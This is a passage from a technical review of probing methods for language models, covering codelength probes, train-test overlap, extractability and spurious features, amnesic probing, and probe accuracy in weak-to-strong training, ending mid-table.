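Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, object that probe losses in general depend on the complexity and scale of whatever the probe predicts. This objection applies fully to a ranking of tasks but hardly at all to a ranking of layers, where the labels stay the same. A researcher comparing tasks should at least use the same number of items for each and divide each codelength by the length of the frequency code.

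### Test words the probe has already seen

Codelength was proposed partly because probes on random encoders scored nearly as well as probes on trained ones. Ray Choudhury and Kalra trace that problem to overlap between training and test sets. They counted how many test items in 17 probing datasets also appear in the training data, since a probe could get those items right by memorising them, whatever the encoder. By their count, a probe could solve 97% of the part-of-speech test set that Hewitt and Liang used by memorisation, along with 71% of one named-entity set, 37% of the coreference set and only 3% of the noun-relation set.

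They define an item as solvable when it occurs in the training data with a single label, and 97% looks too high for that definition. If it were right, a lookup table would be at least about 97% accurate, but Zhang and Bowman's lookup table reached 89.9% on similar text. The figure is more likely the share of test words that occur in the training data at all. In that case, removing the solvable items leaves about 1,600 words that don't occur in the training data.

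Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained linear probes and probes with one hidden layer on the top layers of BERT, RoBERTa, and copies of both with random weights. They scored the probes on the full and filtered test sets. The table gives accuracies for BERT with the hidden-layer probe. The full-set figures are calculated from the relative drops they report.

| Task | Trained, full set | Random, full set | Trained, filtered | Random, filtered |
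|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (newspaper text) | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
| Named entity | 89.3 | 59.7 | 84.6 | 38.5 |
| Semantic role | 84.6 | 59.8 | 80.3 | 51.1 |
| Noun relation | 65.5 | 26.1 | 65.0 | 26.0 |

In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random encoders lost a larger share of their accuracy than the trained ones, and in eight of those the share was more than twice as large. On the filtered sets, the hidden-layer probe was more accurate on the trained encoder than on the random one in all 17 datasets, for both BERT and RoBERTa. The linear probe was more accurate on the trained encoder in 16 datasets for each model.

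The trained BERT led the random one by 14 points on the full part-of-speech set, and filtering widened that gap. In the seven-task experiment, the trained ELMo led its random version by about 2 points. One likely reason for the difference is that the random ELMo kept its trained word vectors and had random weights only above them, while the random BERT was untrained throughout. "Random encoder" baselines in different studies can therefore differ greatly in strength.

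### The case against description-length probes

Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue from these results that codelength may be unnecessary for large probing datasets. They also find it unclear what a shorter code means when Voita and Titov hold the class of probe fixed and change the representations. Minimum description length began as a way to choose between classes of model, such as polynomials of different degrees, for one dataset.

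Their second argument uses the approximation that encoding n labels with a simple model takes about ½ log2 n bits per weight, plus the log loss of the best-fitting probe. The number of bits for the weights doesn't depend on the representation. It would be the same for two encoders of the same width, so on this view comparing that number is pointless.

Both arguments have a good reply. The labels are the same for both encoders, and an encoder with a probe on top is a class of model that maps sentences to labels, so choosing between "a linear probe on BERT" and "a linear probe on random BERT" is ordinary model selection for one dataset. Even if the weights took the same number of bits to encode, the total codelengths would still differ, because the log loss of the best-fitting probe depends on the encoder.

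The approximation is also far off for probes of realistic size. A linear probe from BERT's 768 entries to 48 tags has about 37,000 weights, and with 2.07 million labels the formula gives 387,000 bits for those weights. Voita and Titov encoded the same number of labels with a larger probe on ELMo's first layer in 192 kilobits (about 197,000 bits), including the bits needed to learn the probe. The formula assumes that the labels determine every weight precisely, but the number of weights that need precision depends on the representation.

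Ray Choudhury and Kalra say their paper is not a general criticism of description-length probes. Ray Choudhury also co-authored the framework by Sun and colleagues, which reports prequential codelength alongside mutual information.

The point about repeated items still holds after the reply, because it applies to codelength as well. The random tags on layer 0 compress by a factor of 17 only because words recur, so codelength on such a dataset reflects both what the encoder supplies and what the probe has memorised. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a time-series forecasting model, sets a stricter standard, under which the control labels should take about as many bits as the uniform code, or more. Random tags can't meet this standard if each word keeps the same tag throughout. A simple fix would be to run the prequential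 code as usual but count only the bits for words that did not occur in any earlier block.

### Newer models and wider representations

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ELMo, whose layers all have 1,024 dimensions. Researchers have measured codelength on newer models, but rarely alongside accuracy. Sun and colleagues computed it for five language models, from GPT2-XL to Qwen2.5-7B, and found trends similar to those in their mutual information estimates, but they did not report accuracies for the same probes. No one seems to have ranked current large language models, or their layers, by both measures yet.

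Ranking models by codelength would be harder than ranking ELMo's layers, because larger models usually have wider representations, which give a linear probe more parameters to learn. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe has 513 parameters on the small open model Pythia-70M and 4,097 on Llama-3-8B.

*Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) proves that a trained linear probe for K classes uses at most K − 1 directions of a representation, however wide it is. A probe with 11 answers uses at most ten directions out of 1,024 or more, and a yes-or-no probe uses one. The width still matters during training, because the labels have to identify those directions among many more candidates.

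With 10,000 labels, the approximation for the number of bits needed to send the weights gives about 3,400 for the narrow probe and 27,000 for the wide one. The larger figure is far too high, since sending the labels without any probe takes 10,000 bits. But the direction of the effect is right, because irrelevant entries do lengthen the code, as the 4,093 entries of noise did in the exclusive-or example.

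With plenty of labels, extra width can raise a probe's score even if the model has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, draw on the classical result that a linear probe on a network's random features can recover the quantities behind the input as closely as desired, provided the features are rich enough and there are enough of them. In their simulation, the input was a fixed scrambling of two hidden numbers, and at a width of about 100, a linear probe recovered those numbers from an untrained network about as well as from a trained one. A wide model can therefore beat a narrow one on probe accuracy because of its width, even though the same width lengthens its code when labels are scarce.

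Width alone had a much smaller effect in real vision models. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, an image model with 768-entry representations, for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The average R² was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. But the 0.33 came from a probe with a fixed penalty on large weights, which is harsher on features that vary little. Tuning the penalty raised the random model's score to 0.66. Models of different sizes also differ in how strongly their entries vary, so a fixed penalty can distort comparisons between them too.

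One remedy is to give the probe the same number of inputs for every model, by projecting the representations onto their top *principal components*, the directions along which they vary most. *H-Probes* (2026) reduces representations this way before probing reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters for tree-like structure. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the probe improved as the number of components rose to 50.

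Comparing models on the same number of top components may not be fair to all of them. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model that Kutluozen and colleagues tested, the R² of linear probes on the full representations rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the share of the representation's variance that the probed positions explain fell from 0.257 to 0.169. If a concept accounts for less of the variance in a larger model, a fixed number of top components is more likely to leave part of the concept out.

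The best number of components also depends on the number of labels. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact error of a simplified model of pretraining followed by probing. In that model, with a lot of pretraining data and few labels, it is best to keep a small number of components, but with many labels there is little reason to discard any.

One study probed Pythia models for the sentiment of sentences. With 2,000 labelled sentences, later pretraining checkpoints did best with stronger compression, meaning fewer components. With larger labelled sets, accuracy kept rising as components were added, and with only about 100 sentences the best number of components was high again. Across nine language tasks, results for the 70-million and 410-million-parameter models did not depend systematically on size.

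No single number of components suits every comparison, so it seems better to choose one for each model. In a prequential code, the researcher can choose this number and the weight penalty using labels that Alice has already sent, so the choice does not lengthen the message. Each model also needs its own untrained baseline of the same width. Abdelwahab and colleagues ran such checks separately on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, training probes on random embeddings and on random labels.

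## Whether easily extracted features are the ones a model uses

A short codelength shows that a feature can be learned from few labels, but not that a network will rely on it when another feature also fits the training labels. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) found that the easier a feature is to learn relative to a competing one, as measured by codelength, the fewer counterexamples a language model needs before it stops relying on the competing feature. Later studies support this for codelengths measured before training. After training, a model can make little use of a feature that is very easy to extract.

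### Two features that fit the same labels

The question arose from a failure of BERT. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The model labeled "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the sentences share all their words. In the training data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap had the label "entailment". Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy, so its representations contained the information needed to avoid the mistake.

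Lovering and colleagues reduce the problem to a yes-or-no task with two features. The *target feature* always determines the label. The *spurious feature* usually accompanies the target in training but has no effect on the label. Half the examples in a basic training set have both features and the label "yes", and the other half have neither feature and the label "no", so the two features fit the labels equally well. The researchers replace some of these examples with counterexamples, which have only the spurious feature and the label "no".

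They hypothesize that two quantities predict which feature the trained model uses: the share of counterexamples in the training set, and the prequential codelength of the spurious feature divided by that of the target feature. This ratio is above 1 when the target feature is easier to extract.

### Number sequences

The first test used a small LSTM trained from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always whether the number 2 occurred, and the target feature varied. Codelengths are in kilobits.

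| Target feature | Codelength, target | Codelength, spurious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| The first two numbers match | 175.74 | 0.42 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers match | 242.20 | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers match | 397.64 | 0.37 | 0.001 |

With the easy target, the network made no errors on counterexamples once they made up 0.1% of its training set (200 sequences). With the hardest target, it kept relying on the number 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted that rule.

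The last two codelengths exceed the 200 kilobits needed to encode the labels without a model, because classifiers trained on the first small blocks overfitted. We can use these figures to rank the difficult targets, but not to tell how many bits each takes to learn. The experiment also has no ratios between 0.002 and 1.26, so it cannot show whether reliance changes gradually with the ratio.

### Twenty sentence datasets

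For their language experiments, Lovering and colleagues wrote grammars that generate acceptable and unacceptable English sentences. The target feature was whether a sentence obeyed one of three rules, such as subject-verb agreement. The spurious features included the sentence's length, its tense, the presence of particular words and whether a noun was singular. They combined these features into 20 datasets, each with one target and one spurious feature.

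The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models on 2,000 sentences from each dataset, varying the share of counterexamples from 0% to 50%. As a baseline, they trained an LSTM on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. For each model, they recorded the lowest share at which the F-score, which combines missed and false detections, exceeded 0.99. The table gives the rank correlation between that share and four measures of extractability. The hypothesis predicts negative correlations for the ratio and the difference.

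| Model | Ratio of codelengths | Difference | Target's codelength alone | Spurious feature's codelength alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.84 | 0.44 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.74 | 0.48 | −0.27 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.08 | −0.45 |
| LSTM on GloVe | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0.36 | −0.49 |

When the target was the easier feature to extract, the models learned to use it even from training sets without counterexamples, where the labels did not favour it.

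For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the spurious feature's codelength alone predicts almost as well as the ratio, probably because the spurious features' codelengths varied much more than the targets'. On BERT, the targets' codelengths range from 93 to 443 bits and the spurious features' from 12 to 3,421. Except for T5, the evidence is therefore stronger that models quickly stop using a hard spurious feature than that they quickly start using an easy target.

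The correlations are also quite uncertain because they rest on only twenty datasets. Even if the datasets were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-2's correlation of −0.50 would run from about −0.77 to −0.07, and they are not fully independent because they share three grammatical rules. The result for the pretrained models does hold under a different measure. In an online summary, Lovering and colleagues correlate the ratio with the average F-score and get 0.57 to 0.83 for these models, but only 0.14 for the LSTM. The LSTM learned only 11 of the 20 targets to the required standard, so its correlation in the table is hard to interpret.

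### A codelength for the whole network

To compute their codelengths, Lovering and colleagues trained the entire language model for each block of labels, not just a probe on top of it. The codelength therefore measures how quickly the network learns a feature when fine-tuned from its pretrained weights, whereas Voita and Titov's codelength is a score of frozen representations. Lovering and colleagues nevertheless present their results as a finding about probing classifiers.

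Codelength measured by training the network itself may be better than a probe's codelength for predicting what fine-tuning will do. But the measurement also closely resembles fine-tuning, because the same network learns from similar sentences in both. Sentences with the target feature alone were hard to generate, so the researchers measured the target's codelength by training the model to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one. Counterexamples teach this same distinction during fine-tuning. On the number sequences, where both ways of measuring the target's codelength were possible, they ranked the targets in the same order. The correlations show that how quickly a network learns a distinction by itself predicts how much evidence it needs when a rival feature is present. These experiments did not test whether a linear probe's codelength would predict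 this equally well.

### Reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, applied the same design to a model that learns from rewards instead of labels. GPT-2 continued prompts made from film reviews. It earned a high reward for a positive continuation if the prompt had the target feature, and for a negative continuation if it didn't. In one task the prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a rating above six, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

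Without counterexamples, the reward on prompts with only one of the two features rose with the ratio of codelengths, as the hypothesis predicts. Harder targets also required more counterexamples before the model stopped responding to the spurious feature. Counterexamples had to make up 1% of the training prompts in one task, 5% in the rating task, and 50% in a task that involved counting spaces.

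The exceptions were prompts with the target alone. On most tasks, counterexamples taught GPT-2 to ignore the spurious feature but not to respond to the target in these prompts. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the three kinds of training prompt as separate cases. In the space-counting task, a high share of counterexamples lowered the reward on prompts with both features, apparently because the model had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. Extractability was therefore a more reliable predictor of when the model would stop using the spurious feature than of whether it would learn the target. The evidence is also weaker than in the supervised case, because there were only a few tasks and the researchers discarded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature.

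### A bias that is easier to extract and less used

Both of these studies measured extractability before training. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) measured it after training, with a linear probe on frozen BERT representations, and found almost the opposite relationship. They studied methods that train a weak model to learn a shortcut and then train the main model to focus on examples the shortcut does not explain. One shortcut was to predict entailment when the second sentence of a pair is a subsequence of the first. The table shows the MNLI results, with accuracy on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

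| BERT model | Compression ratio of the shortcut | Accuracy where the shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Most accurate debiased model | 4.7 | 57.6% |

The debiased model relied on the shortcut far less, but the probe extracted it more easily. Mendelson and Belinkov compared six to eight models on each of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. In six combinations, models that improved more on misleading examples tended to have a more extractable shortcut, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was the negation-word shortcut on MNLI (−0.26), which became easier to extract even in some models that did not become more accurate. On SNLI, two debiasing methods made the overlap shortcut harder to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did (ratios of 4.2 and 4.1 against 4.6) but still improved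 accuracy.

These results don't contradict Lovering and colleagues, whose hypothesis concerns the features available before fine-tuning. But they do show that codelengths measured on a fine-tuned model can't be used to identify the features it relies on. One possible explanation is that a model must detect overlap to treat overlapping pairs more carefully.

### Gender in retrieval models

A retrieval model turns questions and documents into vectors and ranks documents by how well their vectors match the question's. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 such models from 25 versions of BERT, with different random seeds, and measured how easily a probe could extract a person's gender and occupation from the vector of a biography. Both were easier to extract from the retrieval models than from the original BERT models. Gender's compression ratio rose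 by 9% to 47%, depending on the seed.

Extractability mostly did not predict the models' performance on 14 retrieval benchmarks. It predicted their scores on a small set of questions that specify a gender, such as who was the first female prime minister of a country, but was not correlated with their scores on similar questions about people that specify no gender.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, projected the vectors onto the directions that the classifier doesn't use, and repeated this until little gender information remained. The compression ratio fell to 1.4. Scores on the gendered questions fell by 5 points and those on the other questions stayed the same, so the models were using gender only to answer the gendered questions.

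The retrieval models also did better on questions about one gender than on those about the other. This gap was just as large after gender information was removed, so the cause is probably in the questions or the documents. Orgad and colleagues found the reverse in 2022 for language models that classify biographies and resolve pronouns. Those models were more biased when gender was easier to extract, and removing it reduced the bias. The tasks may explain the difference, since a classifier trained on biographies can use gender as a shortcut to occupation, while a retrieval model has less opportunity to do so.

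### Which feature gives the shorter total code

The compression account by Marty and colleagues, in which a network settles on the predictor with the shortest total code, explains why extractability and counterexamples should matter together. The length of that code is

total bits = L + N × ℓ,

where L is the number of bits needed to learn the predictor, N the number of training labels and ℓ the predictor's loss per label. Two predictors tie when N equals the difference in their learning costs divided by the difference in their losses.

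In the earlier example, a shortcut that takes 110 bits to learn tied at 600 labels with a better feature that takes 230. A third predictor could also identify each example's source and exploit that source's quirks. It would take 830 bits to learn but lose only 0.1 bits per label.

| Predictor | Bits to learn | Loss per label | Total, 300 labels | Total, 2,000 labels | Total, 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
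| Shortcut | 110 | 0.4 | **230** | 910 | 8,110 |
| Reliable feature | 230 | 0.2 | 290 | **630** | 4,230 |
| Reliable feature plus quirks of the source | 830 | 0.1 | 860 | 1,030 | **2,830** |

The reliable feature gives the shortest code when there are between 600 and 6,000 labels. With fewer labels, a network would learn the shortcut, and with more, it would learn quirks that may mislead it on data from a new source. The account therefore predicts that more data can make a model less robust.

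Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. The digit's colour was an unreliable clue, while a small watermark, chosen from a bank of random patterns, was reliable but took a long time to learn. To measure how hard each feature was to learn, they trained a network on data in which they had shuffled all the other features. They then predicted the dataset size at which networks would switch from the colour to the watermark. The predicted and actual sizes had a correlation of 0.976. As predicted, networks switched at smaller dataset sizes when the colour was less reliable, and at larger ones when the bank of watermarks was bigger.

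Real networks switched between features gradually, because they can combine features in varying proportions. The theory predicts an abrupt switch because it considers only predictors that each use a separate set of features. Marty and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. They suggest that pretraining makes some features easier to learn before fine-tuning begins, which would fit Lovering and colleagues' choice to start from the pretrained weights.

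The formula also applies to Lovering and colleagues' counterexamples. A predictor that uses only the spurious feature can reach zero loss if the data contain no counterexamples. If 1% of the examples are counterexamples, its best possible loss is about 0.07 bits per label, or 142 bits over 2,000 sentences. At 5%, the total is 476 bits. For one of their datasets, BERT's codelength is 443 bits for the grammatical target and 28 bits for the spurious feature, sentence length. The model should use the target once the loss from relying on sentence length exceeds the 415-bit difference between these codelengths, which happens at about 4% counterexamples.

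This calculation uses the difference between the codelengths, whereas Lovering and colleagues mainly use the ratio. In their experiments the difference predicted slightly better for three of the five models, but by at most 0.07, which is too little to favour either measure.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They call the two factors *predictivity*, how reliably a feature indicates the label, and *availability*, how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. They built artificial datasets in which they could set each factor separately. Every input was a vector of 100 numbers that combined a more reliable core feature with a less reliable shortcut. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its contribution to the vector by a constant, which does not change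 how well it predicts the label.

Hermann and colleagues compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier, which should rely somewhat on the shortcut because it carries some information. The networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did. When the shortcut's contribution was 64 times as large as the core feature's, they favoured the shortcut even though it indicated the right label 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear networks had little of it, but adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of wide two-layer networks, that nonlinear networks have the bias and linear ones do not.

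The same thing happened with images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. An image network favoured the larger shape's colour, even when it predicted the label less reliably. This may be one reason image models often rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of the picture than the object does.

These findings broadly agree with the compression account, since a strongly amplified feature should be quicker to learn. But Hermann and colleagues didn't compute codelengths, so their experiments don't show whether an amplitude ratio of 64 corresponds to a large or a small difference in bits. The result for linear networks also suggests caution about linear probes, because a linear probe trained on labels that fit two features would probably make a more balanced choice than the deep network it is meant to represent.

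### Information the model does not use

The main objection to inferring a model's behaviour from a probe is that the model may never use what the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a probe may even be detecting a correlated property, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions in a representation, and accuracy can't show which of them, if any, affects the output.

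*Amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from a layer's representations, much as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed gender. The rest of the model then runs as usual, and the researcher measures how much its performance drops. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the main finding was that how well a probe predicts a property need not correlate with how much the property matters to the model's task, so a property that is very easy to extract may be unimportant.

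Such a test is convincing only if the removal is complete and affects nothing else. Repeated linear projection can leave the property in a nonlinear form, and the compression ratio of 1.4 in the retrieval experiment shows that a little gender information remained. Scores on questions without a gender did not change, which is evidence that the removal did no wider damage.

Interventions can also show where in a model a property has its influence when a probe can't. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) probed Chameleon-7B, a model that processes text and images. A probe on the full representation scored at its ceiling at every layer, so it couldn't show where the information mattered. Changing the representation along one direction had its largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to that direction worked well across roughly the first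 15 layers, so it narrowed the search but didn't single out layer 5.

Two models trained on the same data can use different features. *UNMASK* (2026) ran causal tests on classifiers trained on MNLI. Word overlap had the largest effects, shifting predictions by 11 to 15 percentage points. Two architectures both relied on six of the shortcuts tested, but three other shortcuts, all associated with contradiction, affected only BERT.

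The clearest conflict between usable information and behaviour comes from speech models. *Represented but Ignored* tested four of them on telling questions from statements and on recognising the emotion in a speaker's voice. For linear classifiers, DeSTA2.5's internal states had a full bit of V-information about question versus statement, the maximum for a two-way label. The model still answered "statement" for every clip unless the prompt described the intonation in words. In seven of eleven combinations of model and task, the answers reflected only part of the information in the states, or none of it.

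The researchers then took the difference between a model's average internal states for two opposite classes, such as angry and neutral speech, and added multiples of it to the model's state just before it answered. In all 18 cases, this shifted the answer as they had predicted. In one model, the share of angry clips recognised as angry rose from 37% to 100%. A strong enough push also changed the answer for some clips of the opposite class, so it acted more like a general bias towards one answer than a correction of errors. The experiment shows that later layers can respond to changes in this direction, but not that they do so when nobody intervenes.

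### What a probe finds and a prompted model cannot report

*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compares a probe of Qwen3.8 27B with the model's own answers. The labels record how strongly an audiobook reader stressed each word, on a three-level scale. The model was given only the text.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Give each word its most common label | 62.0% |
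| Linear probe on the word embeddings, without context | 62.9% |
| Linear probe on the best layer | 66.7% |
| Prompt with no examples | 58.6% |
| Prompt with 500 labelled sentences | 62.0% |

The best layer did better than the word embeddings, which shows that the model had computed something about stress from the context. When prompted, however, the model did no better than a lookup table. Recalibrating its answers raised the accuracy only to 62.3%, so the problem was not simply that it used the three levels differently from the labels. Asking which words a reader would say longest and loudest did not help either.

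The model's answers did contain some of the information. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared stressed and unstressed occurrences of the same word. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.69, the prompted model with 0.63, and a probe without context with 0.52. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that the model answers with a plausible reading of the sentence, while the labels follow one particular reader's. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) likewise found that probes could sometimes recover complex features of a problem more accurately than the model could state them.

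Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use "represented" to mean only that a trained linear classifier can recover the information. A model that can't label words by stress when asked might still use its estimate of stress to predict the next word. Deleting the information and measuring the effect on next-word prediction would test whether it does.

### Changing extractability itself

Deleting a feature shows whether a trained model uses it, but not whether the model came to use it because it was easy to extract. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish this either. Features with different codelengths also differ in other ways, and one of those differences might affect both the codelength and which feature the model uses. For example, sentence length changes with every added word, while agreement depends on one noun and one verb.

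To settle the question, a researcher would have to make a feature easier or harder to extract before training, keep the labels and counterexamples the same, and see whether the trained model's reliance on the feature changes. Hermann and colleagues did this by amplifying a feature, and Marty and colleagues did it by enlarging the bank of watermarks. Reliance changed as expected in both cases, which is good evidence that ease of extraction has a causal effect. But both groups trained networks from scratch on artificial data and made the change in the input.

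For pretrained language models, Lovering and colleagues propose training on an intermediate task first. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning a model to parse sentences makes grammatical features easier to extract. A researcher could fine-tune a model this way, check that the codelength of the grammatical target has fallen, and repeat the 20 experiments to see whether the model needs fewer counterexamples. Since any extra training changes the model in many ways, a second copy should receive the same amount of training on an unrelated task for comparison. No one seems to have run this experiment with codelengths.

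## Measuring concept salience in weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, the strong model, or *student*, can learn either the correct answer or its weak supervisor's judgement. If Lovering and colleagues' findings carry over, which one the student learns should depend on how easily it can extract each. Burns and colleagues used probe accuracy to measure ease of extraction, but only for the correct answer.

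### Probing before and after fine-tuning on weak labels

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model from the GPT-4 family (the supervisor) on true labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model (the student) on those labels. They scored the student by the *performance gap recovered*, which is 0% if the student does no better than its supervisor and 100% if it matches a copy of itself trained on true labels. When the smallest supervisor trained the largest student, the median over 22 language tasks was about 25%.

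The salience experiment compared five ways of getting answers from the strong model. The probes were logistic regressions on its final activations, and the accuracies were averaged over a subset of the tasks.

| Fine-tuning | Probe | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Weak labels | Below 72% |
| None | True labels | 72% |
| Weak labels | None | Below 78% |
| Weak labels | True labels | 78% |
| True labels | None | 82% |

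The ten-point gap between probing and fine-tuning with true labels shows that the final activations do not represent most of these tasks fully linearly. Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of that gap, although many of the labels were wrong. The probe on the fine-tuned student also did noticeably better than the student's own answers, so the student's activations contained information about the correct answer that its outputs did not reflect. Mendelson and Belinkov found a similar difference between what a probe could extract from their debiased models and how those models behaved.

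Burns and colleagues suggest first using weak labels to make a concept more linear, then extracting it with simpler, probe-based methods. They also tried to raise salience without labels. Before training a model to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, they fine-tuned it to generate the replies, both good and bad. This raised the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the comparison model had the same extra training. They did not probe for salience before and after this step, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that salience was the cause.

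### What a single accuracy leaves out

A rise from 72% to 78% could come from very different loss-data curves. The figures below are invented probe accuracies for a pretrained model and two possible students.

| Labels for the probe | Pretrained model | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 70% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 76% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 78% | 78% |

With 10,000 labels, probes on the two students reach the same accuracy. The concept has become much easier to learn from student 1, where a hundred labels give nearly the accuracy that took 10,000 on the pretrained model. In student 2, the concept has become more linear, but this helps only a probe trained on plenty of data. The two students could have equal V-information, but the codelength would be far shorter for student 1. A model that learns a concept readily should resemble student 1, so a single accuracy can't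 show whether salience in this sense has increased.

The experiment also measured only the correct answer, so it gave no information about how easily the student could learn the supervisor's mistakes.

### Probe accuracy across pretraining

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether probe accuracy tracks weak-to-strong performance over the course of pretraining. They took 154 pretraining checkpoints from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, and trained each on labels from a model of about a billion parameters in the same family. The tasks were to pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two replies. Roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints did not outperform the smaller model that supplied their labels. Accuracy then rose across later checkpoints and levelled off.

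They compared this accuracy with the accuracy of a linear probe on the last layer, over the first 50 checkpoints. For each predictor, the table gives R², the share of the variation in the student's accuracy that it explains, and the size of the rank correlation. Evaluation loss is the standard measure of pretraining progress.

| Model and task | R², probe | R², evaluation loss | Rank correlation, probe | Rank correlation, evaluation loss |
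|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpful | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Pythia, harmless | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| OLMo, helpful | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| OLMo, harmless | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is the better predictor. This is clear for Pythia, but for OLMo, evaluation loss does as well or better on one of the two statistics in each task.

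The first 50 checkpoints include the steep early rise, when almost any two measures that improve with pretraining will correlate. The later checkpoints, where both accuracies fluctuate, would be a harder test. The main text describes the student as a linear head on a frozen network. If so, the student and the probe are both linear classifiers on the same vectors, one trained on weak labels and the other on true ones, and some of the correlation comes from that shared setup.

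Mehri and Schütze (2026) found a stronger result with a different kind of fine-tuning in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took 70 relations that language models already know, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. For example, they might fine-tune a model to answer "crab" for Paris and other European places, then test it on Munich, without ever mentioning continents. In each of eleven models, a linear probe's accuracy on the original relation before fine-tuning correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on held-out subjects. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling jointly for how well the model recalled the relation, the number of answers, the number of training examples and how often the subjects occur in pretraining text. The probe also helped predict mistakes,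 since a fine-tuned model's wrong word tended to stand for an answer the probe had ranked highly.

This is good evidence that linear readability before fine-tuning predicts what a model will generalise. But every training label was correct, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would learn a concept or a supervisor's errors.

### The cost of leaving errors unexplained

The compression account of Marty and colleagues offers a way to put that choice in bits. Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. A student that learns the true concept perfectly can predict each weak label with a probability of 0.9. Its average cost per label is

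0.9 × log2(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log2(1/0.1) = 0.469 bits.

That is 469 bits for 1,000 labels and 4,690 bits for 10,000. A student that copies the supervisor exactly avoids this cost, but has to learn where the supervisor goes wrong. Copying gives the shorter total code when

extra bits needed to learn the errors < 0.469 × N,

where N is the number of weak labels.

If the errors follow a pattern that takes 1,000 bits to learn, copying the supervisor takes 531 more bits than the alternative at 1,000 labels and 3,690 fewer at 10,000. The two options tie at about 2,130 labels. They tie sooner when the supervisor is less accurate. At 70% accuracy, unexplained errors take 0.881 bits per label, so the tie for the same pattern comes at about 1,130 labels.

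Random errors never reach this point, because a student can only memorise them, and at any dataset size this takes slightly more bits than it saves. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, listing which ones takes about 464 bits, plus up to 10 bits to specify that there are 100, while memorising them saves 469 bits. Random errors also contribute almost nothing to excess description length.

Most errors fall between these extremes. Suppose all the supervisor's errors lie in one group of examples, and learning to recognise the group takes 500 bits. The last column gives the student's accuracy on the true labels if it learns to recognise the group and always gives the supervisor's most likely answer.

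| Size of the group | Supervisor's error rate in the group | Bits per label after learning | Labels needed to recover 500 bits | Student's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0 | 1,066 | 90% |
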